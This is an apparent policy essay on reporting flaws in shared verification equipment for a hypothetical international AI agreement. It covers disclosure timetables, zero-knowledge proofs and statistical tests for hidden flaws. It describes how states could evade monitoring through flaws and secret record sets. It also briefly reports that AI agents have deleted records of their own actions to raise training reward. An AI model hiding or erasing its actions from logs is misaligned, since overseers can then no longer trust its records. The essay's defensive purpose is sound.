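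A state that honestly reports a flaw first needs a way to convince the other side. Its report should include a test that the other side can repeat on its own equipment, along with all the relevant data, even results that weaken its case. The parties to an AI agreement could also decide which instruments to trust and which readings to discard before anyone reports a flaw. In 1959 the scientists were still arguing about these questions, and by then each answer favored one government. If the two sides disagree about a reported flaw, experts from other countries could run the test.

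The report also shouldn't give A an obvious advantage over B. Tsarapkin suspected that the Americans wanted more inspections, and the new estimates did imply a need for more. Rewarding A with extra inspections abroad for reporting a flaw would raise the same problem, because B could reasonably suspect that A had exaggerated the flaw to get them. The secretariat could wait to grant the reward until it had reproduced the flaw. Until the flaw is repaired, any extra inspections needed should apply equally to both states, and A should still have to observe the limits on its own AI program.

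A report of a flaw would be easier to accept if it came with a proposed repair. Two months after the first briefing, Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that four simple changes could restore the Geneva system's original capability, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Wadsworth had no such repair to offer in January, which left the Soviets free to assume the worst. But State A shouldn't have to find a solution before it reports a flaw, so the agreement could oblige both states to begin work on one as soon as the secretariat confirms the flaw.

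B also needs some other check on A if the taps stop working, since it can't be expected to trust A for months. The agreement could list temporary measures, such as closer monitoring of power use, that end automatically once the repair is complete. It should prohibit tariffs, export controls and other penalties for honest reports. But the Omicron bans show that a prohibition without consequences is easy to ignore. Each party could pay a deposit into a joint fund, which the secretariat would use to compensate any party penalized for reporting. A great power could afford to lose its deposit, so this would discourage small reprisals more than large ones.

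A state that shares its data and methods and raises a false alarm in good faith should also face no penalty. Otherwise, governments will wait to report problems until they are certain. Any earlier use of a reported flaw to cheat or spy would still fall under the more limited amnesty for past use.

The agreement can do less about opposition at home. Wadsworth's problem with the Senate arose partly because Americans had thought the Geneva system was more reliable than a design based on one explosion could be. Governments could reduce the risk of such opposition by saying from the start that the equipment will have flaws and that finding and repairing them is part of running it. Legislators who hear about repairs every few months are less likely to treat the next one as a scandal.

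## Who should be told, when, and how much

Even if A decides to report the flaw in the tap, the agreement has to specify who receives the details and when. If A tells B everything at once, B knows how to cheat until engineers replace the taps. If A waits for a repair, B keeps relying on a broken check, and someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. The software industry has faced a similar problem for decades and usually relies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and later tells the public, on an agreed timetable.

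### How software companies do it

A coordinated disclosure normally has four steps:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and confirms that it is real.
3. The vendor writes and tests a fix. It may warn other companies whose products contain the same code, on condition that they keep quiet until an agreed date.
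4. The vendor releases the fix, and the finder publishes the details then or some weeks later.

A finder who gets no answer can ask a coordinator for help. One of the oldest is CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University. According to its document *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take the case and then contacts the vendor.

Finders also set a deadline for publication, because otherwise a vendor could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, long allowed 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install a fix. On November 13, 2026, it announced a stricter schedule, set out in *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our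 coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. The exceptions listed for Anthropic in the table come partly from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Organization | Time before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days now, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 | Flaws already under attack, flaws already public, and rare cases such as some hardware flaws |
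| Anthropic | 90 days now; for reports from January 1, 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; 14 extra days if the vendor is making progress |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Active attacks, unusually serious or trivial flaws, and flaws that require changing a standard |

### Why the deadlines are shrinking

AI has made long embargoes less safe. Anthropic explained that the old rules assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, and it no longer believes either assumption. RAND put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years. At the rediscovery rate this implies, a rival has a 3.5% chance of finding the flaw during a 90-day embargo. If the rival instead has an even chance of finding it within a year, the risk over 90 days rises to 16%, and cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers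 that risk to 5.5%.

Attackers can also now work out a flaw from its fix so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay as zero, and Project Zero has dropped the 30 days it used to give users to install a fix. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes full technical details. Project Zero's view seems more convincing wherever attackers can examine the fix. But users fix flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. Aspen Digital put the average time from a flaw's publication to its first use in an attack at under a day. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities had risen from 32 days to 43.

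A shorter deadline doesn't guarantee a faster repair. Vendors warned Project Zero that some might stop trying if they couldn't meet the new limit, which is one reason Project Zero is phasing in the change. Anthropic has struggled to keep even its 90-day promise. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 flaws that had passed the deadline without publication, and in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were overdue.

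Project Zero will also stop tying its publication date to whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. Deciding this often took several exchanges per report, and the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Two rival governments would have far more trouble agreeing that a repair was complete, so a treaty deadline shouldn't depend on that agreement either.

### Telling a rival

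Coordinated disclosure works because the vendor normally wants the flaw fixed and has little other use for it. But only two states can repair the shared tap, and each could use the flaw to cheat.

A could give the details only to the technical secretariat, but B would still learn them before long. B has to examine every new tap before allowing it into its data centers, and comparing the old and new designs would probably reveal what had changed. If attackers can work out a flaw in a large program from its fix almost at once, B's engineers can surely do the same for a device with only a few functions. B will therefore know how to cheat by the time it receives the new design, and the parties can only choose which other protections are in place by then.

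That is a reason to report a flaw that enables cheating in two stages. A would first warn B and the secretariat that the tap is unreliable, then hand over the method only after both states had added other checks.

A flaw that allows spying should be disclosed in a different order, because the state that hears first may be able to protect its own data while still reading the other's. State A should therefore give State B the full details immediately, before changing its own equipment.

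The number of people told should also be small. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo. A group of 20 then has an 82% chance of keeping the secret, while a group of 200 has only a 13% chance.

### Who hears early

The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown led to one of the longest embargoes of this kind. In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm that a program could exploit their processors to read other programs' data. Several other researchers found the flaws independently, although some affected chips dated from the 1990s. Repairs required changes to operating systems and to code inside the processors, so Project Zero let its 90-day deadline pass. The companies planned to publish on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and guessed the reason, so the companies published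 on January 3, 216 days after Horn's report.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel told selected customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, about the flaws during the embargo but did not tell the US government. The government's computer emergency team learned of them from the public announcement. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks and had informed companies that could help protect users. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government used the information. The secrecy still did some harm. CERT/CC, which had not been told either, first advised people to replace their processors and only later to install updates.

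Intel could choose whom to tell because it was protecting its own products. Under an AI agreement, a government would suspect bad faith if it learned that its rival's companies had heard about a flaw first. The agreement should therefore name the early recipients in advance, including whoever has to instruct data center operators when the flaw becomes public.

Outsiders may also press to join a closed disclosure group. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it gave 11 large organizations and about 40 others access to its Mythos model, according to *Policy Pulse*, while smaller vendors and many open-source projects had none. Partners initially had to keep their findings inside the program, but Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped that rule in May 2026. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* said American lawmakers worried that limits on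 disclosure would weaken wider defenses. Countries that rely on an AI agreement without running its equipment would probably demand early warnings too. They could reasonably be told that a component is unreliable, but they don't need to know how to exploit it.

### When a company has to tell its government

An embargo among companies works only if they can keep the flaw secret from their own governments, which Chinese law makes difficult. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own network product has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, usually long before a fix exists. The same rules forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker.

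Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso examined where these reports go in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They concluded that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, and that the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, can obtain them through that channel. The study is good evidence that the agency has access to the reports, but it doesn't link any particular attack to one. Microsoft had gone further in 2022, writing that Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the rules. Better tools or more hackers could also explain the increase.

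The Chinese government has also punished a company for telling the maintainers first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it. The ministry learned of the flaw from others in December and suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

If a Chinese company built part of the tap, it would have to tell its government about a flaw within two days but might break the law by telling the secretariat. An American partner that warned the company would in effect be warning the Chinese government. The agreement should exempt reports to the secretariat from national bans on disclosure. It should also treat a flaw as known to a state once that state's manufacturers have confirmed it. The United States has no equivalent rule for ordinary software, but its agencies could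 hear of a flaw through a contract or an informal phone call, so China would have similar reason to worry.

Microsoft has already had to decide what to share with companies subject to the Chinese rules. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given security companies early details of flaws so that their products can block attacks when the fix comes out. In July 2025 attackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, exploited flaws in its SharePoint document software to break into hundreds of organizations. The first attempts came on July 7, a day before Microsoft released its initial fixes. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro suspected that a member of the program had leaked the details, but nobody has publicly proved this.

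Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. These companies now get a general written description at the same time as the fix, Bloomberg reported that August. An AI agreement could also separate the warning about a flaw from the method of exploiting it, but B would need more than the warning because it has to approve the repair.

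### How an embargo breaks

About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use the PHP programming language. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that word of two critical flaws in PHP leaked in October 2026, before the fix was released. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on some servers without logging in.

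According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's developers had known about part of the problem since 2024, when one of them saw the first signs, but nobody then knew how to turn the error into a working attack. Every possible repair had drawbacks. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one, and work stalled for months at a time. The repair became urgent on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif and a team at OpenAI independently reported the same underlying error.

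The embargo on the PHP flaws lasted ten weeks, then broke down within a day. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes a forum post, a leaked screenshot of an attack tool, and a security company that publicly confirmed the flaws. The forum user later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The developers moved the release up a day, to October 21. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday.

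Participants also disagreed about when they could break the embargo. Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation had accused the software supplier Chainguard of doing so. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks had justified shipping fixes early, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not withstand scrutiny.

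Some people may have known about the flaws even before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fix (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026), and several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). An insider could have leaked the details earlier, or an attacker could have found the flaws independently. A month later, PHP had to correct an incomplete fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

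An embargo between two governments would involve far fewer people, so an accidental forum post is less likely. A stalled decision is more worrying. PHP's developers all wanted a repair and still lost months trying to agree on one, and A and B might each have a reason to delay. If they can't agree on a repair design within a set time, the secretariat's engineers should choose one, and a state should be able to reject it only by demonstrating a defect. The agreement also needs a rule for ending the embargo early. The secretariat could end it once it had evidence of a leak or an attack, so that neither state had to act on a rumor.

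### Flaws that nobody can fix quickly

Deadlines of 30 or 45 days work only if someone can write a fix and send it out. When that isn't possible, for example because a flaw requires changes to a technical specification, Anthropic agrees on a longer timetable with the vendor. An error in the tap's hashing rules would be such a flaw, because both states would have to change the rules everywhere at once.

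Physical devices are often harder to repair than software. Inspectors use seals to tell whether someone has opened a container, and a company can't send out an update for a seal that is already attached. In the 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested 94 kinds of seals and found that one practiced person could defeat every one of them quickly with simple tools. But Johnston also found that many attacks had cheap countermeasures, such as training inspectors to look for particular signs.

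*A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* (Johnston, 2009) proposes scoring a flaw before deciding how widely to reveal it. The score depends partly on how easily an adversary could exploit the flaw and whether the people at risk could do anything about it. The higher the score, the stronger the case for full publication rather than telling only a few people or nobody. The method is useful as a checklist, but A and B would score the same flaw differently if they stood to gain different amounts from it, so they would do better to agree on the scoring before either finds a flaw.

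The taps will also need sealed cabinets, so Johnston's work applies to them fairly directly. If someone finds a way to open a cabinet without leaving a trace, the parties should first look for a change in procedure that would expose the attack. If there is none, publishing the method would help a cheat without giving inspectors a countermeasure. The parties should still announce that an intact cabinet is no longer evidence that nobody has opened it, or third countries will keep trusting it.

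### Proving a flaw without handing it over

If A warns B before revealing the method, B needs some reason to believe that the flaw exists. A could deposit a hash of its description of the flaw with the secretariat, so that it can later prove when it wrote the description. A should add a long random number to the description before hashing it, because otherwise B could hash likely descriptions until one matched.

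The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a hash of nonsense would look the same. Its date is also only as reliable as whoever records it. Anthropic had listed 7,349 hashes by November 2, 2026, but it takes their dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the hash was computed. Under a treaty, the secretariat would have to record when each hash arrived. A sudden deposit might also alert B, so each state could deposit the same number of hashes every week, using dummies to make up the number.

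A zero-knowledge proof can show that the flaw is real. It convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement would be "I know an input that makes this published program do something forbidden." The proof works roughly as follows:

1. A and B turn a run of the program into a long list of simple arithmetic checks. Every check holds only if the program really reached the forbidden result.
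2. A runs the attack privately and commits to all the intermediate values, which locks them in without showing them.
3. B sends random challenges that A can answer reliably only if the locked values pass the checks. The answers reveal nothing else about the values.

In a simple version, a liar has a one-in-two chance of surviving each challenge. The chance of surviving 40 challenges is 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

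DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the development of such proofs through its SIEVE program. In 2021 it announced that researchers at the company Galois could prove in about eight minutes that they knew of a flaw in a program for the Game Boy Advance handheld console. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced proofs for known flaws in larger programs, including Heartbleed in OpenSSL. To keep the proofs manageable, the researchers revealed some information about which parts of the program the attack used.

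The tap is a promising candidate for this kind of proof because its logic is small and fixed. A could prove that it knows a stretch of traffic that the published design lets through without hashing. It could also prove that its earlier hash commitment covers that traffic, so it could not substitute another flaw later. Moscow dismissed the American data as a pretext in January 1959, and B would have trouble doing the same with a warning backed by these proofs.

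But B would also know for certain that searching a small design will succeed, and could have its AI models start immediately. The proof would therefore gain only as much time as that search takes. It also covers only the published design, so it can't prove that someone tampered with a chip at the factory or that a cabinet can be opened without a trace.

For a cabinet, A could give a demonstration instead. The secretariat would put a secret number in each of 20 sealed cabinets and toss a coin for each one to decide whether A should open it. A would take all 20 away, report the numbers from the chosen cabinets to the secretariat and return them all. B's inspectors would then say which ones A had opened. To support a claim that they could detect the method, they would have to be right about all 20, and guessing would succeed less than once in a million attempts. They would not need to watch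 A open the cabinets, though an opened cabinet might still give them clues about the method.

### An illustrative timetable

The dates in the illustrative timetable below are guesses. In both cases the flaw allows cheating. Engineers can design, build and install replacement taps in about three and a half months, but nobody knows how to build a better cabinet.

| Day | Tap that misses some traffic | Cabinet that opens without a trace |
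|---|---|---|
| 0 | A confirms the flaw in a test and deposits a hash commitment | A does the same |
| 3 | A warns B and the secretariat at the same hour and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, but not the method | A gives the same kind of warning and offers a demonstration |
| 5 | Both states start extra checks | Both states start extra checks, and A gives the demonstration within a week |
| 14 | A gives the method to a joint repair group, which keeps it under embargo | A gives the method to a joint repair group, which keeps it under embargo |
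| 45 | The group chooses a new design, or the secretariat does if the group can't agree | The group finds no repair, and the parties stop counting an intact cabinet as evidence |
| 120 | Both states finish replacing the taps, and the extra checks end | The extra checks continue, and the group looks for a repair again every six months |
| 150 | The secretariat publishes the method, and A reveals the text behind its hash | The secretariat has announced that the cabinets are unreliable but keeps the method secret |

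The extra checks have to work before B knows the method, so they can't target it too precisely. Closer monitoring of power use, more frequent visits and a second tap of a different design would cover many possible flaws without revealing this one.

The parties should prepare these checks in advance. Suppose that B, once it knew a flaw existed, would take an average of 30 days to find it, with a constant chance of success each day. If the checks start two days after the warning, B has about a 6% chance of finding the flaw before they begin. If the parties spend a month negotiating first, that chance is 63%.

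The joint repair group might have six engineers from each state and three from the secretariat, working in a building where they can't use their own phones or computers. These precautions help prevent leaks to the press or a third country, but A should assume that B's government will know the method from day 14. If anyone leaks it before the planned disclosure date, the secretariat should give both states the details immediately.

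Once B knows the method, it may prefer a slow repair. The timetable discourages delay by keeping the extra checks in both states until the last tap has been replaced, but this would not work if B had also found a way around those checks. The dates for choosing a design and finishing the work should therefore be binding, and a state that refuses to let engineers in should be penalized.

Publishing the tap's flaw does little harm by day 150, because the faulty devices are gone, and it lets outside researchers look for similar errors in the new ones. Since July 2025, when Project Zero reports a flaw in ordinary software, it has publicly named the affected product within about a week (Willis 2025). Naming a device as small as the tap that early could start a worldwide search for the flaw while the old taps were still in use. Until the replacement is complete, the secretariat could tell the public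 only that it has found a fault in monitoring equipment and added other checks.

The method for opening the cabinets may not stay secret. A university laboratory could find it independently and publish it, or an engineer from the repair group could sell it. The parties should therefore choose extra checks that would still work if everyone knew how to open the cabinets.

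## Whether anyone could tell that a state had kept quiet

A timetable for sharing a flaw starts only if A reports it. If A says nothing, B has to show both that the flaw exists and that A knew about it. B can test its own copy of the tap for the flaw, but it has no similar test for what A knew, and A can always say that its engineers never found the flaw.

An honest state would also have trouble proving that it had not hidden a flaw. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without keeping full records, and it could not later convince inspectors that they were gone. The United States invaded in 2003 after its intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had such weapons, a mistake Cankaya cites as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence. A state that never found a flaw would have even less evidence to offer than Iraq did, because it would have no destroyed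 weapons to dig up.

### Evidence that a state knew

Signs that a state has exploited a flaw are good evidence that it knew about the flaw, because nobody repeatedly exploits one by accident. B might notice that A's data centers draw more power than their recorded work needs, or that A has acquired secrets that could only have come through the tap. But a state that hides a flaw without using it leaves no such signs.

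Leaked files can reveal that a state knew of a flaw, even if it never used it. After the Shadow Brokers leak, anyone could run the NSA's tools and see that they worked, so the agency could not plausibly have been unaware of the flaws. A leaked memo is weaker evidence, because the accusing state has a motive to forge one. Even a working attack program proves only that its author knew of the flaw, and the accusing state still has to show who wrote it and when.

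Witnesses could fill that gap, but few people would know about an unused flaw. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about a violation, including the researchers doing the hidden work, the officials who ordered it, the engineers who got around the checks, and data center staff. If A never uses the flaw, only its finders and the officials who decided to keep it need to know. Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of telling B. A secret shared by 300 people would then have a 95% chance of reaching B within a year, while one shared by ten would have only a 40% chance of reaching B within five years.

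A witness who can demonstrate the flaw is more convincing than one who only heard about it. But an engineer could have discovered the flaw after leaving A's service, so B would still want a dated record. The agreement could require each state to send the secretariat a weekly hash of its search records. In an inquiry, A would have to produce records that match the hashes, and failing to do so would itself be a breach. This would stop A from rewriting its files later, but A could still keep a second, secret set.

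#### Logs of AI searches

An AI system that searches for flaws can record every instruction, test and result, far more than human engineers usually write down. These logs could show exactly when A's system confirmed a flaw, but A controls them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that tamper protection can show that nobody altered a log but not that the log is complete, because a line that was never written leaves no gap. AI agents have also deleted records of their own actions, sometimes without being told to, when this raised their reward in training.

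A secretariat could require a joint laboratory to number every action at its source, which would reveal missing entries. But the count is reliable only if no action can bypass the counter, and everything done in a secret laboratory would bypass it. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the counter, and the range that should have contained the true total in 95% of trials did so in only 0.2%.

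The verification system itself might help reveal a search for flaws. If A used a monitored data center to run a large AI search, B could select the records of that search for a check, as it could with any other work. The parties could require states to register searches for flaws in the shared equipment and treat an unregistered search as a breach. B would then only need to show that A had run an unregistered search, which is easier than showing what A found. This wouldn't catch a search on a few computers outside the monitored sites, or one that A hid using a flaw it already had.

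### Telling a cheat from a malfunction

If B finds something odd in A's records, A may blame a fault, and some excuses of this kind are easy to test. If a stray particle disturbed the computers in the sealed room, repeating the calculation should make the mismatch disappear. If it disturbed the original computation, the mismatch will remain, but studies cited by Baker and colleagues put memory errors of this kind at no more than about 30 per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, 3,000 sampled records that each took one device-hour would contain about 0.0001 errors, so A could not credibly blame stray particles for three mismatches in a month.

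Software mistakes and poor judgments by AI inspectors are likely to be much more common. A reader of Cankaya's draft warned that a state could hide cheating among these false alarms, but a long series of alarms is more informative than a single one. Suppose honest operation produces an average of 20 false alarms a month and cheating adds five. An honest state would have 25 or more alarms in about one month out of six, so a single bad month proves little. Over a year, B would expect 240 alarms from an honest state but see about 300 from a cheating one. An honest state would reach 300 only about once in 10,000 years.

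This calculation depends on knowing the honest rate. A could raise that rate during the trials by letting its equipment run badly, which would make later cheating harder to detect. Because the technology is shared, B can partly guard against this by comparing A's alarms with those from the same equipment in B's own data centers and in the secretariat's laboratory. The workloads would have to be similar. The laboratory's figures matter most, because B could be cheating too.

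For the investigations that Cankaya leaves unspecified, Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly serious responses to ambiguous findings:

1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts.
2. It examines the suspicious site or activity more closely, for example by checking more records there.
3. It uses more intrusive methods, which could eventually include reading the prover's code.
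4. In extreme cases, it demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI computers while the investigation continues.

They also consider partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, so that a state can't build up a serious violation from many ambiguous ones. Such penalties would sometimes punish an honest state for faulty equipment. Extra inspections at the state's own expense seem a fairer response to unproven suspicion, and they would encourage the state to maintain the equipment well.

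None of this would help if A's flaw produced no anomalies, as with a tap that misses some traffic. If investigators did find the gap, they would still have to work out whether A had used it. Missed traffic from a hidden training run would suggest that A knew about the gap, while ordinary customer traffic would suggest an accident.

### Planting flaws to see who reports them

Software testers have long tried to estimate how many flaws a search has missed, and two of their methods could be adapted to look for signs that a state has kept quiet about flaws it found. No government is known to have used either method on a rival, so the applications below are only suggestions.

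Harlan Mills of IBM proposed "seeding" in 1972, according to the magazine article *Software Quality*. One person plants a known number of flaws in a program and others search it. If they find eight of ten planted flaws and 40 real ones, they assume they have also found 80% of the real flaws and estimate that the program contained about 50 real flaws.

The method works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, AI systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that they found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and 18 real ones. By Mills's formula, the code would have contained about 23 real flaws, leaving only five undiscovered, which is hard to believe for so much code. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest that counts 63 planted flaws, found that a standard testing tool could detect 34 of them.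 The organizers had made some easy to find on purpose, to test how well the systems could repair them. Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

A secretariat could use planted flaws to test whether states report honestly. For example, it could plant 20 minor flaws and 20 that would allow cheating in a test copy of the tap, after independent teams have confirmed that the two kinds are equally hard to find. If A then reports 16 minor flaws and only four serious ones, the difference is unlikely to be luck, because an honest team that reported 20 of the 40 would include 16 or more minor ones about once in 5,500 attempts.

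A could defeat this test in two ways. It could compare the test copy with the real taps in its own data centers to identify the planted flaws, then report all of those and keep secret any flaw that appeared in both. To prevent this, the secretariat would have to run the test before either state knew the final design. A could also withhold some minor flaws so that the two groups matched, and it would lose very little by doing so.

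Real flaws could provide a similar test. If nine out of ten independent teams find a flaw within a month, a search by A with comparable tools had about a 10% chance of missing it. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing five such flaws would be about one in 100,000, so A's failure to report any of them would suggest that it had kept quiet. But one weakness in A's tools could explain all five misses. A could also say that it never searched, unless the agreement required it to. And the test works only for easily found flaws, which are least worth hiding because B would probably find them soon anyway.

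### Estimating the total from overlap

The other method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. It multiplies the two searchers' totals and divides by the number of matches, as in the test of rediscovery on a tap. If A reports 30 flaws, B reports 24 and 12 of them match, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12, or 60. Together they have reported 42 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 18 unreported.

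Those 18 may be flaws that nobody has found or flaws that A is hiding. In each row of the table below, the equipment really contains 60 flaws.

| What happened | Reported by A / B / both | Estimated total | Estimated unreported | Actually unreported | Of these, secretly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B report everything they find | 30 / 24 / 12 | 60 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| A finds all 60 and withholds a random half | 30 / 24 / 12 | 60 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
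| A withholds 10 flaws that only it found | 20 / 24 / 12 | 40 | 8 | 28 | 10 |
| A and B both withhold all flaws that allow cheating, a third of the total | 20 / 16 / 8 | 40 | 12 | 32 | 14 |

The first two rows have identical reports, so no calculation based on those reports could distinguish an honest A from one that knows every remaining flaw. The last two rows are worse, because selective withholding makes the equipment look safer than it is. A state has good reason to withhold this way, since the most valuable flaws to keep secret are the ones it thinks its rival has missed. Withholding can also bias the estimate upward. If A withheld six of the 12 flaws that B also reported, the estimate would rise to 96.

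Theodoro encountered the same weakness when using the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions by AI agents no log had recorded. In a live test, the estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 valid runs. But in simulations where actions missing from one log were also a fifth more likely to be missing from the others, the range contained the true number only 19% of the time. The range was barely wider than before, so no one could have detected the error from the result alone.

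The estimate can also be wrong when states report honestly. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on documents with known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Two states would count as only two inspectors, so the secretariat would need several other teams. It would also have to recognize when two reports describe the same flaw. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how biologists overestimate populations when errors in genetic tests make one animal look like two. If the secretariat recognized only eight of the 12 matches in the example, its estimate would be 90 instead of 60.

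The number of flaws that searchers can find also changes. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) notes that removing one flaw can make others reachable. In the DARPA contest, one easily triggered flaw kept stopping a program before the AI systems could reach two deeper ones. All teams should therefore search the same unchanged version.

#### Comparing secret lists

*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to checking for overlap between the flaws that different states know about. The proposed system would let governments compare their secret flaws without revealing them to one another. Each state describes a flaw in a standard form that gives the type of weakness, the product and the faulty function, and then hashes the description. The states' computers jointly compare the hashes using cryptography that keeps each list private. Each state learns only which of its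 own flaws another state also has. In a simulated run for five states with up to 500 flaws each, the comparison took about 31 minutes. Reinhold and colleagues expect states to be more willing to disclose a flaw once they know that another state has it too.

The system doesn't estimate how many flaws exist, and a state can leave its most valuable secret flaws off the list. But if only two states take part, each would learn from a match that the other had kept the same flaw secret. Neither could accuse the other without revealing that it had done the same, so they might agree to report the flaw together under an amnesty.

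The approach is riskier for a tap than for ordinary software because a tap has only a few functions. B could enter every plausible description and see which ones matched A's secrets. To prevent this, the secretariat would need to require proof, perhaps a zero-knowledge proof, that each entry described a real flaw.

### Is a duty worth having if nobody can check it?

Supporters of a duty to report would say that it is useful even if B can rarely prove that A knew of a flaw, because it strengthens officials who object to secrecy and makes silence a breach in itself if the secret comes out later. They could add that amnesty makes sense only if there is an offense to forgive.

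The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed for years about whether to believe it. The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the program's institutes and defected to Britain in 1989.

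The ban on biological weapons had not stopped the Soviet program, and it seems to have given few Soviet officials effective grounds to object. Ken Alibek, one of the program's leaders, later said he had believed the United States was also cheating until he visited American sites in 1991. An official who believes a rival is cheating may think a duty to report flaws would put honest states at a disadvantage.

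The ban was more useful after Pasechnik defected. The United States and Britain could privately confront Soviet leaders with a violation of a treaty they had signed, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program and ordered its end. But nobody punished Russia. Complaints under the convention go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Even with something close to an amnesty, Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign visitors.

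Hiding a flaw takes only a few people and no factories, so it is easier than hiding a weapons program, and B would have a smaller chance of learning the truth than Western governments had in the 1980s. However, an AI agreement would have other checks that limit what a state can do with a hidden flaw, whereas the convention had none. A reporting duty is probably still worth including, since it adds little burden and makes any later exposure more serious. But neither state should relax its other checks because the duty exists.

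If no one can check whether states report the flaws they find, states may also accuse each other falsely. In 2022 Russia used the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure to allege that the United States was running biological weapons work in Ukraine. The Security Council refused to order an investigation, and the convention had no inspectors to settle the matter. A state that wanted an excuse to leave an AI agreement could similarly accuse another of hiding a flaw.

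The parties should therefore handle suspicions privately at first. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles collapsed in 2019 after its joint commission failed to resolve accusations from both sides. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states should raise concerns early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. Under an AI agreement, suspicion alone could justify questions and extra inspections. A penalty for silence should require stronger evidence, such as an authenticated record from before the reporting deadline, or several independent witnesses who describe a flaw that the secretariat can reproduce.
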